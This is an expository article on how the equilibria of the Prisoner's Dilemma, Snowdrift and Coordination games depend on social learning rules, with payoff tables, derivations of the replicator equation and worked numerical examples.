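# How the equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift and Coordination games change under different social learning rules

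## Three games and what an equilibrium of a population is

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread or disappear in a population whose members repeatedly play the same game with one another. It took off in biology in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to fights between animals, measuring payoffs in reproductive success instead of money. Social scientists then borrowed it for human behaviour, where "evolution" often means a change in beliefs and norms over time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. In this setting, a strategy can disappear simply because people stop using it. They often do so through social learning, which means learning from what others do or earn instead of from one's own results alone.

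Much of this work concerns three small games. When people copy those who earn more, a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma ends with nobody cooperating, one playing the Snowdrift game settles at a steady mixture of cooperators and defectors, and one playing the Coordination game ends with everyone using the same strategy, which can be either of the two. It is less obvious whether these outcomes hold under other learning rules, which differ in what a person who reconsiders observes and in how likely each observation makes a switch. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, reviewed a large body of models and concluded that details of how people update, and of whom they meet, can change the outcome qualitatively. Judging the effect of a learning rule therefore requires first knowing how far the payoffs determine the outcome without it.

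### The games and their payoffs

In each game, two people choose at the same time, with no binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector earns T, the temptation. The same four payoffs apply to both players, so a table needs to show only the earnings of the player who picks the row.

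The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor makes the same offer to both. A prisoner who confesses while the accomplice stays silent goes free, and the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole; if both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on a firearms charge. Silence is cooperation with the accomplice and confession is defection. From highest to lowest the payoffs run T, R, P, S, for instance:

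| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation and in 1950 had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners for an audience of Stanford psychologists.

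*Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives a simpler way to derive such a table. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, so R = b - c, S = -c, T = b and P = 0. With b = 3, c = 1 and a basic income of 1 for everyone, this produces the table above. Defecting gives a payoff 1 higher in both columns because the defector saves the cost whatever the other player does.

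In the Snowdrift game the cooperator shares in the benefit. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, describes two drivers in a blizzard, one on each side of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. If both shovel, both get home and split the labour. If only one does, both still get home, but the digger has done all the work. If neither does, they sit there until spring. With a benefit of 5 for getting home and a total labour cost of 4, two shovellers earn 5 - 2 = 3 each, a lone shoveller earns 5 - 4 = 1, the driver who lets the other dig earns 5, and two drivers who wait earn nothing:

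| Snowdrift | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 0 |

In the Snowdrift game, the payoffs from highest to lowest are T, R, S, P, so only the two lowest have swapped places compared with the Prisoner's Dilemma. This swap makes the best choice depend on the other player. It is now better to shovel if the other player will not, and to stay put if the other player will.

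Behavioural ecologists call this type of game Hawk-Dove, and economists and political scientists often call it Chicken, according to EvoLudo, a site of interactive tutorials on evolutionary games. In Hawk-Dove, two animals compete for a resource. Doves share it, hawks fight for it, and a dove that meets a hawk retreats. Hauert shows that this story is equivalent to the Snowdrift one. If the resource is worth 4 and an injury costs 6, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and leaves it 0. Two hawks, each with an even chance of winning or being injured, expect (4 - 6)/2 = -1. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the Snowdrift table above, with doves as cooperators and hawks as defectors. Roca and colleagues use these same four numbers under the Hawk-Dove name.

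The Coordination game in its Stag Hunt form goes back to a remark of Rousseau's about hunters who leave their posts when a hare runs by. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turns it into a choice between hunting deer, which takes two, and hunting hare, which anyone can do alone. In his basic version a share of the deer is worth 4, hunting deer alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other does. He also admits a variant in which the hare hunter does a little better when the other is off after the deer, since nobody then competes for the hares. The following table has that feature in a stronger form:

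| Coordination | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, the payoffs from highest to lowest are R, T, P, S. The best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, so there is no temptation to defect. But cooperating is risky. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt deer or hare expects 2.5 from the deer and 3 from the hare. Skyrms concludes that two rational people can still reach the better outcome but need some trust. In *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) use "coordination game" more broadly, for every two-strategy game in which each strategy earns more the more people use it.

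### The payoff advantage of cooperating

A large population now replaces the two players. At any moment each person is either a cooperator or a defector, and people meet in random pairs. The cooperator share x is the fraction of the population that currently cooperates, so a random partner is a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 - x. The population has to be large so that one person's switch between cooperating and defecting doesn't noticeably change x, and so that luck in the draw of partners evens out among cooperators and among defectors.

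A cooperator earns xR + (1 - x)S on average, and a defector earns xT + (1 - x)P. The difference between them is the payoff advantage of cooperating:

D(x) = x(R - T) + (1 - x)(S - P)

The first term is what cooperating gains or loses against cooperators, weighted by how often one meets them, and the second term does the same for meetings with defectors. For the three tables it comes to this:

| Game | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | D(x) | D(x) = 0 at |
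|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3x | 1 + 3x | -1 | nowhere |
| Snowdrift | 1 + 2x | 5x | 1 - 3x | x = 1/3 |
| Coordination | 5x | 2 + 2x | 3x - 2 | x = 2/3 |

D(x) is always a straight line in x. It runs from S - P, where everyone defects, to R - T, where everyone cooperates, so the payoff order alone fixes its sign at both ends. In the Snowdrift game, the line starts above zero and ends below it, so cooperating gives the higher payoff when cooperators are rare and the lower payoff when they are common. In the Coordination game, it starts below zero and ends above it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both ends are below zero. The line is flat there only for particular payoffs. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, which Roca and colleagues use, it slopes from -1 to -2. Hauert (2003), in *2×2 games*, adds the remaining case, in which the line is above zero at both ends. Cooperating then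 always gives the higher payoff, so there is nothing to explain.

When the line crosses zero, it crosses at x = (P - S)/(P - S + R - T), a formula that *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives for any game of this size. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs doesn't change D(x), which is why the basic income in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the extra 1 in Hawk-Dove made no difference.

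### Nash equilibrium, for two players and for a population

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy earns the highest expected payoff possible against the others' strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The Coordination game has one equilibrium in which both players hunt deer and another in which both hunt hare. The Snowdrift game has two equilibria in which one driver digs and the other waits.

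The lopsided pair is of no use to a single population. Something would have to tell the two drivers which of them is the digger, and people who meet at random and all stand in the same position have nothing of the kind to go by. What carries over is the symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy. *Net gains in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) states the general result: the Nash equilibria of a population are exactly the symmetric equilibria of the two-player game. (Writers who say that Hawk-Dove has no equilibrium without randomising have the symmetric kind in mind.)

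A population is at a Nash equilibrium when nobody could earn more by using the other strategy. Universal defection is an equilibrium if D(0) is zero or negative, universal cooperation is one if D(1) is zero or positive, and a mixture is one only if D(x) = 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has one equilibrium, at x = 0, the Snowdrift game has one, at x = 1/3, and the Coordination game has three, at x = 0, 2/3 and 1.

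In the two-player Snowdrift game, the equilibrium at 1/3 is a mixed strategy, a plan to act at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose one driver shovels with probability 1/3. The other driver expects 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/3 from shovelling and 5 × 1/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 5/3 from waiting, so shovelling with probability 1/3 is as good as any other choice. Because the expected payoffs are equal, neither driver has a reason to choose 1/3 over, say, 1/2. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994) points out that a player at such an equilibrium always has infinitely many other strategies that do equally well, which makes the equilibrium potentially unstable.

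Suppose instead that 3,000 of 9,000 drivers always shovel and the other 6,000 never do. Anyone who meets a random member of this population still has a 1/3 chance of meeting a shoveller. Both types average 5/3, so nobody can gain by switching. No one randomises here, and the 1/3 is the share of drivers who shovel. *Evolutionary games on graphs* makes this distinction, explaining that each player in effect faces one opponent who plays the population's average as a mixed strategy, although no member need play that strategy. Conversely, if all 9,000 drivers shovelled with probability 1/3, about 3,000 would shovel on any given night, and *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) treats the two descriptions as the same distribution of actions. One would have to follow the same drivers through several storms to tell the two populations apart, because counting shovellers on a single night would not distinguish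 them.

Nash gave this reading himself in his 1950 doctoral thesis, where he called it the mass-action interpretation. Participants need only experience of how well the various strategies do, not full knowledge of the game or skill at complicated reasoning. Kuhn and colleagues reprint the passage, which never appeared in Nash's published papers and stayed largely unknown for decades. Nash imagined a separate population for each position in the game, whereas the Snowdrift example has one population for both. Maynard Smith came to treat mixed strategies as population shares through biology.

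An equilibrium of this kind can leave everyone worse off than if they all cooperated. At x = 1/3 every driver averages 5/3, but each would get 3 if everyone shovelled. For this reason, Doebeli and Hauert count the Snowdrift game as a social dilemma alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Rest points, stable states and basins

The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not imply that a population will reach one, or stay there after a small disturbance. That depends on how people switch between cooperating and defecting. A rest point is a cooperator share x at which the switches in the two directions balance, so x stays constant. A stable state is a rest point to which the population returns after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting shares from which the population moves to it.

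Payoffs alone determine the Nash equilibria, but rest points, stable states and basins also depend on how people change strategies. A rest point therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, if everyone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and it never occurs to anyone to defect, x = 1 is a rest point, even though each person could earn 4 instead of 3 by defecting.

The simplest assumption about how the population changes is that the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads, as it does when people copy those with higher payoffs. The sign of D(x) then gives the direction in which x moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, x falls from every mixed starting point until nobody cooperates. In the Snowdrift game, D(x) is -0.2 at x = 0.4, so the share of shovellers shrinks, and +0.25 at x = 0.25, so the share grows. In both cases x moves back towards 1/3, a stable state whose basin of attraction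 includes every share except 0 and 1.

The Coordination game has an equilibrium that is not stable. At x = 2/3 deer hunters and hare hunters both average 10/3, so nobody has a reason to change. But at x = 0.7 the deer hunters earn 3.5 against 3.4 and their share rises further, while at x = 0.6 they earn 3.0 against 3.2 and their share falls. The equilibrium at 2/3 therefore separates two basins, with every share below it leading to universal hare hunting and every share above it to universal deer hunting. The basin of the worse outcome, where everyone earns 2 instead of 5, is twice as wide as the basin of the better one. Skyrms draws the uncomfortable conclusion for social reform that a population close to universal hare hunting returns to it under a large class of ways in which people might adapt.

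## How a social learning rule becomes an equation

For a strategy with a higher payoff to spread, people have to notice that it does better and switch to it. How often this happens depends on what they can see and how strongly they react. A learning rule, called a revision protocol in the technical literature, specifies both for a person who reconsiders whether to cooperate. *Our very first model*, a chapter of an online textbook on simulating evolutionary games, lists the rule as one of four building blocks, along with a population, a game and a procedure for choosing who reconsiders. The usual procedure gives each person an imaginary alarm clock that rings at random moments, an image used in *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024). People keep the same strategy between rings, so only a few reconsider at any moment.

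### What a learning rule specifies

A learning rule specifies whom or what the reviser observes, what the reviser compares, and how the comparison determines the probability of switching. Under "imitate if better", the rule in the textbook's first model, the reviser observes one random person, compares that person's latest payoff with the reviser's own, and always switches if the other person earned more. Changing any of these three parts gives a different rule. For example, the reviser could observe ten people instead of one, compare average payoffs instead of latest payoffs, or be more likely to switch when the payoff gap is larger.

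Rules also differ in how much information they require:

| Information used | What the reviser looks at | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Others' average payoffs | What cooperators and defectors earn on average | Switch more readily the larger the other strategy's lead |
| Others' single payoffs | What one other person earned in one game | Switch if that person earned more |
| Others' behaviour only | What several other people do | Adopt the more common strategy |
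| One's own payoff only | Whether the latest payoff was good enough | Switch if it was not |

Average payoffs are the hardest of these to observe. Someone who sees a defector earn 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't tell whether defecting earns more on average or the defector happened to meet a cooperator. People who see only behaviour have no payoffs to compare. A rule that uses only a person's own payoff isn't strictly social learning, but it works in these games because there are only two strategies, so a person who gives up one must take up the other.

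### Counting the switches

Let u be the chance that a defector who reconsiders switches to cooperating, and v the chance that a cooperator who reconsiders switches to defecting. Both can depend on the cooperator share x. Measure time so that each person reconsiders once per unit of time on average. Defectors make up a share 1 - x of the population, so they add (1 - x)u to the cooperator share per unit of time, and switches the other way take away xv. The share changes by the difference between this inflow and this outflow:

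dx/dt = (1 - x)u - xv

*An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) gives this equation for any rule with two strategies. Only u and v differ between rules. Even at a rest point, many people may still be switching in both directions.

Under proportional imitation, a reviser meets one random person and, if that person earns more, copies them with a probability proportional to their lead. Dividing the lead by K, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the table, gives this probability. K is 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5 in the other two games. We assume for now that people compare average payoffs, so a cooperator's lead over a defector is D(x).

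A defector who reconsiders meets a cooperator with probability x and then switches with probability D/K if D is positive, and never if it is negative. In symbols, u = x × max(D, 0)/K, where max(D, 0) means D or zero, whichever is larger. A cooperator who reconsiders meets a defector with probability 1 - x, and the defector's lead is -D, so v = (1 - x) × max(-D, 0)/K. Putting both into the equation gives

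dx/dt = x(1 - x) × [max(D, 0) - max(-D, 0)]/K

The bracket always equals D. If D is 2, it is 2 - 0, and if D is -1, it is 0 - 1. Therefore

dx/dt = x(1 - x)D(x)/K

The constant K affects only how fast x changes. If the unit of time is long enough for each person to reconsider K times on average, K drops out and leaves dx/dt = x(1 - x)D(x), the replicator equation. The factor x(1 - x) appears because copying requires a cooperator and a defector to meet. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone does the same thing, because nobody has a different behavior to copy.

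### One round among 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and 600 of them cooperate. Cooperators average 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and defectors average 2.8, so D = -1. Everyone then reconsiders once. About 40 per cent of the 600 cooperators, or 240, meet a defector. Defectors earn 1 more on average, so each of these cooperators switches with probability 1/4, and about 60 switch. About 60 per cent of the 400 defectors, also 240, meet a cooperator, but none switches because cooperators earn less. This leaves about 540 cooperators. The formula gives the same change in the cooperators' share, 0.6 × 0.4 × (-1)/4 = -0.06.

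More players switch when they compare single payoffs instead of averages. At this share, a cooperator's latest payoff was 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, and a defector's was 4 or 1 with the same probabilities. A cooperator who got 0 and meets a defector who got 4 always switches, while one who got 3 and meets a defector who got 1 never does. Over all four combinations, the 240 cooperators who meet a defector switch with an average probability of 0.37, which gives about 89 switches. Defectors now switch too, because one who got 1 may meet a cooperator who got 3. This happens in 24 per cent of their 240 meetings, and the defector switches half the time. That gives about 29 switches, so the net loss of cooperators is still 60.

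The two results agree for any payoffs. When a cooperator and a defector meet, the chance that the defector would copy the cooperator, minus the chance of the reverse, is the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's, divided by K, whichever of them did better. Averaged over many meetings, this becomes the difference between their average payoffs, divided by K, so good and bad luck cancel out. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, Fontanari (2024) gives an elementary proof along these lines, which he describes as non-rigorous. The proof depends on the chance of copying rising linearly with the payoff lead. Fontanari shows that a curved relation, such as the popular Fermi rule, doesn't lead to the replicator equation when people compare single payoffs.

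The figure of 60 is an expected value. Under the rule with average payoffs, each of the 600 cooperators switches with probability 0.1, so the actual number of switches typically differs from 60 by about 7. Among a million people, it typically differs from 60,000 by about 230, a far smaller fraction. *Mean Dynamics*, a later chapter of the textbook, gives three conditions under which such an equation is a good approximation: a large population, a low chance of reconsidering at any one moment, and a finite stretch of time. The second condition matters because payoffs change as people switch, and people who all reconsider at once can't react to those changes. The difference is tiny in this example, where the equation gives 539 cooperators after one unit of time instead of the 540 expected if everyone reconsiders at once. The third condition matters because, given long enough, a finite population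 can reach by chance a state that the equation rules out.

### From reproduction to imitation

The replicator equation came from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price had described when a mix of strategies resists a small group of deviants, but not how a population with a different mix changes over time. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) modelled that change by assuming that each individual keeps one strategy for life, passes it on to its offspring, and reproduces at a rate equal to its payoff. The share of cooperators then grows at a rate equal to their payoff minus the population's average payoff. Because cooperators make up a share x of the population, this difference is (1 - x)D, and x changes by x(1 - x)D per unit of time. Individuals in this model don't learn. Taylor and Jonker mentioned that individuals might also switch to strategies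 that are doing well, but they didn't model this.

In 1992 the physicist Dirk Helbing derived the equation from this second mechanism in *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*. In his model, when two people meet, one may copy the other, change behaviour to avoid doing the same as the other, or adopt a compromise. The model gives the replicator equation if people change behaviour only by copying, and copy only when they expect to gain, with a readiness equal to the expected gain. One of his examples is pedestrians who have to pass each other on the left or on the right, a coordination problem in which either convention works if enough people follow it.

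Helbing assumed the rule, whereas Schlag asked why anyone should use it in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996; journal version 1998). In Schlag's model, a person repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs, sees what one other person chose and earned, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower the expected payoff of someone who takes a random person's place in the population, whatever the payoffs of the actions.

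This requirement rules out trying an action that neither person has just used, because that action might be the worst one. It also means that when two people with different actions observe each other, the difference between their chances of switching must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. "Imitate if better" violates the requirement. Suppose one action always gives a payoff of 1, and another gives 4 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, which is 1.6 on average. Someone with the safe action sees a higher payoff 40 per cent of the time, but someone with the risky one sees a higher payoff 60 per cent of the time, so the population drifts towards the worse action. Proportional imitation gives more weight to larger payoff differences, so people leave the safe action with probability 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3 and the risky one with probability 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15.

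Several of the rules that pass the test tie for raising expected payoffs the fastest. Schlag preferred proportional imitation among them because it is the only one under which people never copy someone who did worse. It also involves the fewest switches and the least random variation in the population's average payoff. But people have to know the highest and lowest possible payoffs to scale their chance of switching. And if they could see average payoffs, Schlag notes, the best rule would be to always copy whoever does better.

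The larger limit concerns games, where payoffs depend on what others choose. Schlag extends the result to people who play against a separate population, and counts an improvement as a better reply to what that population is doing now. In the Prisoner's Dilemma among 1,000 people, people play against the same population they copy from. The 60 who switch to defecting raise their average payoff from 1.8 to 2.62, but everyone else loses 0.18, and the population's average falls from 2.2 to 2.08. A rule can therefore be sensible for each person who follows it and still lower the population's average payoff.

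### Different rules with the same equation

Two rules that need less information than proportional imitation also lead to the replicator equation, as *Mean Dynamics* shows. Under linear attraction, the reviser ignores their own payoff and copies a random person with a probability that rises with that person's payoff. Under linear dissatisfaction, the reviser copies a random person without considering that person's payoff, with a probability that rises as the reviser's own payoff falls. Schlag had already identified the dissatisfaction rule as one of those that give the same expected payoffs as proportional imitation.

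Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) added a pairwise comparison rule in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*. A random person compares payoffs with another random person and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/2 + (w/2) × (lead/K), where the lead is the other person's payoff minus the first person's. The number w, between 0 and 1, measures how much payoffs matter. At equal payoffs the probability of copying is 1/2, and people sometimes copy those who earn less. Fontanari objects that copying lower earners is an unnecessary feature and conflicts with the idea that people imitate the successful, although he grants that real imitation involves some error.

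For the same 600 cooperators and 400 defectors, the rules produce these expected numbers of switches if everyone reconsiders once, with w = 1 in the pairwise comparison:

| Rule | Chance of copying the person met | Cooperators who switch | Defectors who switch | Change in cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation, average payoffs | lead/4, if positive | 60 | 0 | -60 |
| Proportional imitation, single payoffs | lead/4, if positive | 89 | 29 | -60 |
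| Linear attraction | other's payoff/4 | 168 | 108 | -60 |
| Linear dissatisfaction | (4 - own payoff)/4 | 132 | 72 | -60 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1/2 + lead/8 | 150 | 90 | -60 |

In a large population, the cooperator share follows the same path under each of these rules, although individuals behave differently. A smaller w in the pairwise comparison rule slows the change without altering the path.

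Traulsen and colleagues introduced their rule as an alternative to the Moran process, a standard model of reproduction in a population of fixed size. In each step of the Moran process, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring inherits its strategy and replaces a randomly chosen individual. Fitness is 1 - w + w × payoff, where w sets the weight of the game's payoff relative to a fixed baseline. The process can also describe learning, in which a random person gives up their strategy and copies someone chosen with probability proportional to fitness. This requires information about the whole population, whereas a pairwise comparison requires information about only two people.

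Traulsen and colleagues found that, under each rule, the random part of the motion shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the population size N grows, leaving a deterministic equation. The pairwise comparison rule gives the replicator equation with a constant speed factor of w/K. The Moran process gives x(1 - x)D(x) divided by the sum of the population's average payoff and (1 - w)/w. Maynard Smith had already used an equation of this form, the adjusted replicator equation, and had asked whether it or the replicator equation describes evolution better. Traulsen and colleagues concluded that the answer depends on how individuals reproduce or copy.

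In a single population the divisor is positive, so it doesn't change the direction of motion or the rest points, but it does change the speed, by an amount that depends on the share of cooperators. With w = 1 and 600 cooperators out of 1,000, the average payoff is 2.2, and the Moran process removes 0.24 × 1000/2.2, or about 109, cooperators per 1,000 steps, compared with 60 under pairwise comparison. Adding 10 to every payoff would cut the Moran rate to about 20, because a lead of 1 matters less when everyone earns a lot, but would leave the pairwise rate at 60. In simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma with 200 individuals, a tenth of them defectors at the start, Traulsen and colleagues found that the Moran process reached universal defection much faster than pairwise comparison did.

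## Copying the better paid: one stable outcome, a stable mix, or two stable outcomes

Proportional imitation, pairwise comparison and the Moran process require different information, but they all move a population in the same direction. Their agreement rests on five premises:

1. One large population plays the game. Its members meet at random, and only a few of them reconsider at any moment.
2. People who reconsider look at what cooperators and defectors earn on average. The larger the lead of the other strategy, the more likely they are to adopt it.
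3. Only payoffs make a strategy attractive. People come across cooperators and defectors in proportion to their numbers, and being common or rare gives a strategy no further advantage.
4. People compare the two strategies with each other, not with a personal standard of what is good enough.
5. Nobody switches by mistake or to experiment, and luck does not affect how the cooperator share changes.

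So while both strategies are in use, x rises exactly when D(x) is positive and falls exactly when it is negative.

To see why, let p be the chance that a defector who meets a cooperator copies them, and q the chance that a cooperator who meets a defector does so. Since people meet the two types in proportion to their numbers, u = xp and v = (1 - x)q in the equation for switches, which becomes

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(p - q)

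Both p and q rise with the lead of the person met. A cooperator's lead is D(x) and a defector's lead is -D(x), so p is larger than q exactly when D(x) is positive. In *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) call rules of this kind monotone imitative dynamics.

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinite population, random meetings, no mutations, and change in proportion to payoff differences. The premises above leave out proportionality because the direction of change depends only on the sign of D(x). They are also stricter than necessary. Under linear dissatisfaction, for instance, the population follows the replicator equation even though people look only at their own payoff.

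### Where each game ends

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D(x) is -1 everywhere, so the cooperator share x falls from every mixed starting point. The odds of meeting a cooperator are x/(1 - x), and dividing the replicator equation by x(1 - x) shows that the logarithm of these odds changes at the rate D(x). The logarithm therefore falls by 1 per unit of time, so the odds shrink in proportion to e^(-t).

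Suppose 90 per cent of the population cooperates at the start. The odds are then 9 to 1, and they fall to 1 to 1 when 9e^(-t) = 1, at t = ln 9, or about 2.2. After another 2.2 units of time, only 10 per cent still cooperate. Each person reconsiders four times per unit of time in this game, so the fall from 90 to 50 per cent takes about nine reconsiderations each. Traulsen and colleagues solved the same equation for a general cost c and benefit b, and their formula also gives 4 × ln 9, or about 8.8, reconsiderations for b = 3 and c = 1. The share of cooperators approaches zero but never reaches it.

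In the Snowdrift game, the payoff difference is D(x) = 1 - 3x, so the share of shovellers moves towards 1/3 from either side. The change slows as the share nears 1/3, because the payoff difference shrinks. Close to 1/3, the gap halves about once per unit of time.

The Coordination game turns out to be the Snowdrift game run backwards. Let y be the share of hare hunters, so y = 1 - x. Then D(x) = 3x - 2 becomes 1 - 3y, and because y falls whenever x rises,

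dy/dt = -y(1 - y)(1 - 3y)

Apart from the minus sign, this is the equation for shovellers in the Snowdrift game. The share of shovellers moves towards 1/3, while the share of hare hunters moves away from 1/3 at the same speed. A hare hunter share of 1/3 corresponds to x = 2/3, the tipping point between the two basins. Any small gap from this point doubles about once per unit of time.

| Game | Stable states | Average payoff there | Average payoff if all cooperate | Unstable rest points under copying |
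|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | x = 0 | 1 | 3 | x = 1 |
| Snowdrift | x = 1/3 | 5/3 | 3 | x = 0 and x = 1 |
| Coordination | x = 0 and x = 1 | 2 and 5 | 5 | x = 2/3 |

The population's average payoff is 1 + 2x in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 6x - 3x² in the Snowdrift game and 2 + 3x² in the Coordination game. All three rise with the cooperator share x, so the average falls whenever x does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it drops from 2.8 at 90 per cent cooperation to 2 at 50 per cent and 1 at zero. In the Snowdrift game, it drops from nearly 3 to 5/3 if almost everyone shovels at first, but rises from 0.57 to 5/3 if only 10 per cent do.

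Under copying, universal cooperation is a rest point of the Prisoner's Dilemma (last column of the table) because nobody has a defector to copy, but it is unstable. If one member of a population of a million defects, half the population defects about 14 units of time later. Universal defection is therefore the game's only stable outcome, but not its only rest point. The Snowdrift game also has an unstable rest point at universal defection, since a population in which nobody shovels stays that way under pure copying until somebody starts to shovel.

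### Choosing the better strategy without copying anyone

In the Snowdrift game, somebody would get out of the car if people worked out the better strategy for themselves. The standard model of this is the best response rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced in 1991. A person who reconsiders looks at the current share of cooperators, works out which strategy earns more against it, and adopts that strategy, even if nobody else uses it. People must know the payoffs and the share of cooperators, but they don't need anyone to copy.

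Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, prove that best response and the replicator equation move a population in the same direction in every symmetric game with two strategies. They credit the result to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Under best response, if cooperating earns more, every defector who reconsiders switches (u = 1) and no cooperator does (v = 0), so dx/dt = 1 - x. If defecting earns more, u = 0 and v = 1, so dx/dt = -x. Under the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(1 - x)D(x). For any share strictly between 0 and 1, both rates are positive when D(x) is positive and negative when it is negative. The two rules therefore have the same tipping points, stable states and basins of attraction.

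Best response and proportional imitation differ in speed. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that starts with 90 per cent cooperators, the share of cooperators under best response is x = 0.9e^(-t), where t is the number of reconsiderations per person. Half the population defects after 0.6 reconsiderations each, against about nine under proportional imitation. In the Snowdrift game, best response takes the share of cooperators from 90 per cent to exactly 1/3 in about one reconsideration each, and it stays there. Under the replicator equation, which describes proportional imitation, the share approaches 1/3 but never reaches it.

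Two further rules appear beside these in a table by Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*. One dates from work by Brown, von Neumann and Nash around 1950, the other from a 1984 paper by Smith. With only two strategies, all four reduce to simple formulas:

| Rule | What a person who reconsiders does | dx/dt if D(x) > 0 | dx/dt if D(x) < 0 |
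|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Copies a better-paid person, more readily the larger the lead | x(1 - x)D | x(1 - x)D |
| Best response | Adopts whichever strategy earns more | 1 - x | -x |
| Smith | Considers a strategy directly and adopts it more readily the more it beats their own payoff | (1 - x)D | xD |
| Brown-von Neumann-Nash | Considers a strategy directly and adopts it more readily the more it beats the population's average | (1 - x)²D | x²D |

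Hofbauer and Sandholm describe what such rules have in common with a condition called positive correlation. Unless the population is at rest, the growth of each strategy's share times its payoff, summed over all strategies, must be positive. With two strategies, the cooperators' share grows by dx/dt and the defectors' share by -dx/dt, so the sum is dx/dt × D(x). The condition is then the same as the sign rule, under which x rises when D(x) is positive and falls when it is negative. Any rule that satisfies it moves the population in the directions already described for the three games. The rules differ in speed and in what happens when everyone uses the same strategy. Under the last three rules in the table, people can adopt a strategy that nobody uses, so universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer a rest point.

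### Large steps and other ways of scoring

The sign of D(x) gives the direction of change but not how far the population moves before people reconsider. In the Snowdrift game, suppose 40 per cent of drivers shovel, everyone reconsiders at the same moment, and each person copies a better-paid driver with a probability of 3.2 times the difference in payoff. Waiting pays 0.2 more than shovelling. Sixty per cent of the shovellers meet a waiting driver, and each of these switches with probability 0.64, which leaves about 25 per cent shovelling. Shovelling now pays more, and the next round takes the share back to 40 per cent. The population keeps jumping between about 24 and 40 per cent and never settles at 1/3, because each jump is in the right direction but overshoots.

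The readiness to switch used so far, a fifth of the lead, is much lower, so the steps are too short to overshoot in this way. In *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) construct, for every game of the Snowdrift type, a slightly altered version of proportional imitation that becomes chaotic when the steps are long enough. Two populations that start from certain nearly equal shares then come arbitrarily close and drift apart again infinitely often. The premises let only a few people reconsider at any moment to avoid such long steps.

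*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) shows that changing how people score the strategies has a more drastic effect. It models one agent planning a move before playing. The agent treats each strategy as a hypothesis about the opponent, and reads its payoffs as the number of times the opponent will cooperate and defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs of 4 and 1 for defecting stand for four cooperations and one defection, with a likelihood of x⁴(1 - x). The payoffs of 3 and 0 for cooperating stand for three cooperations, with a likelihood of x³. Because x³ is always larger, the replicator equation now leads to universal cooperation.

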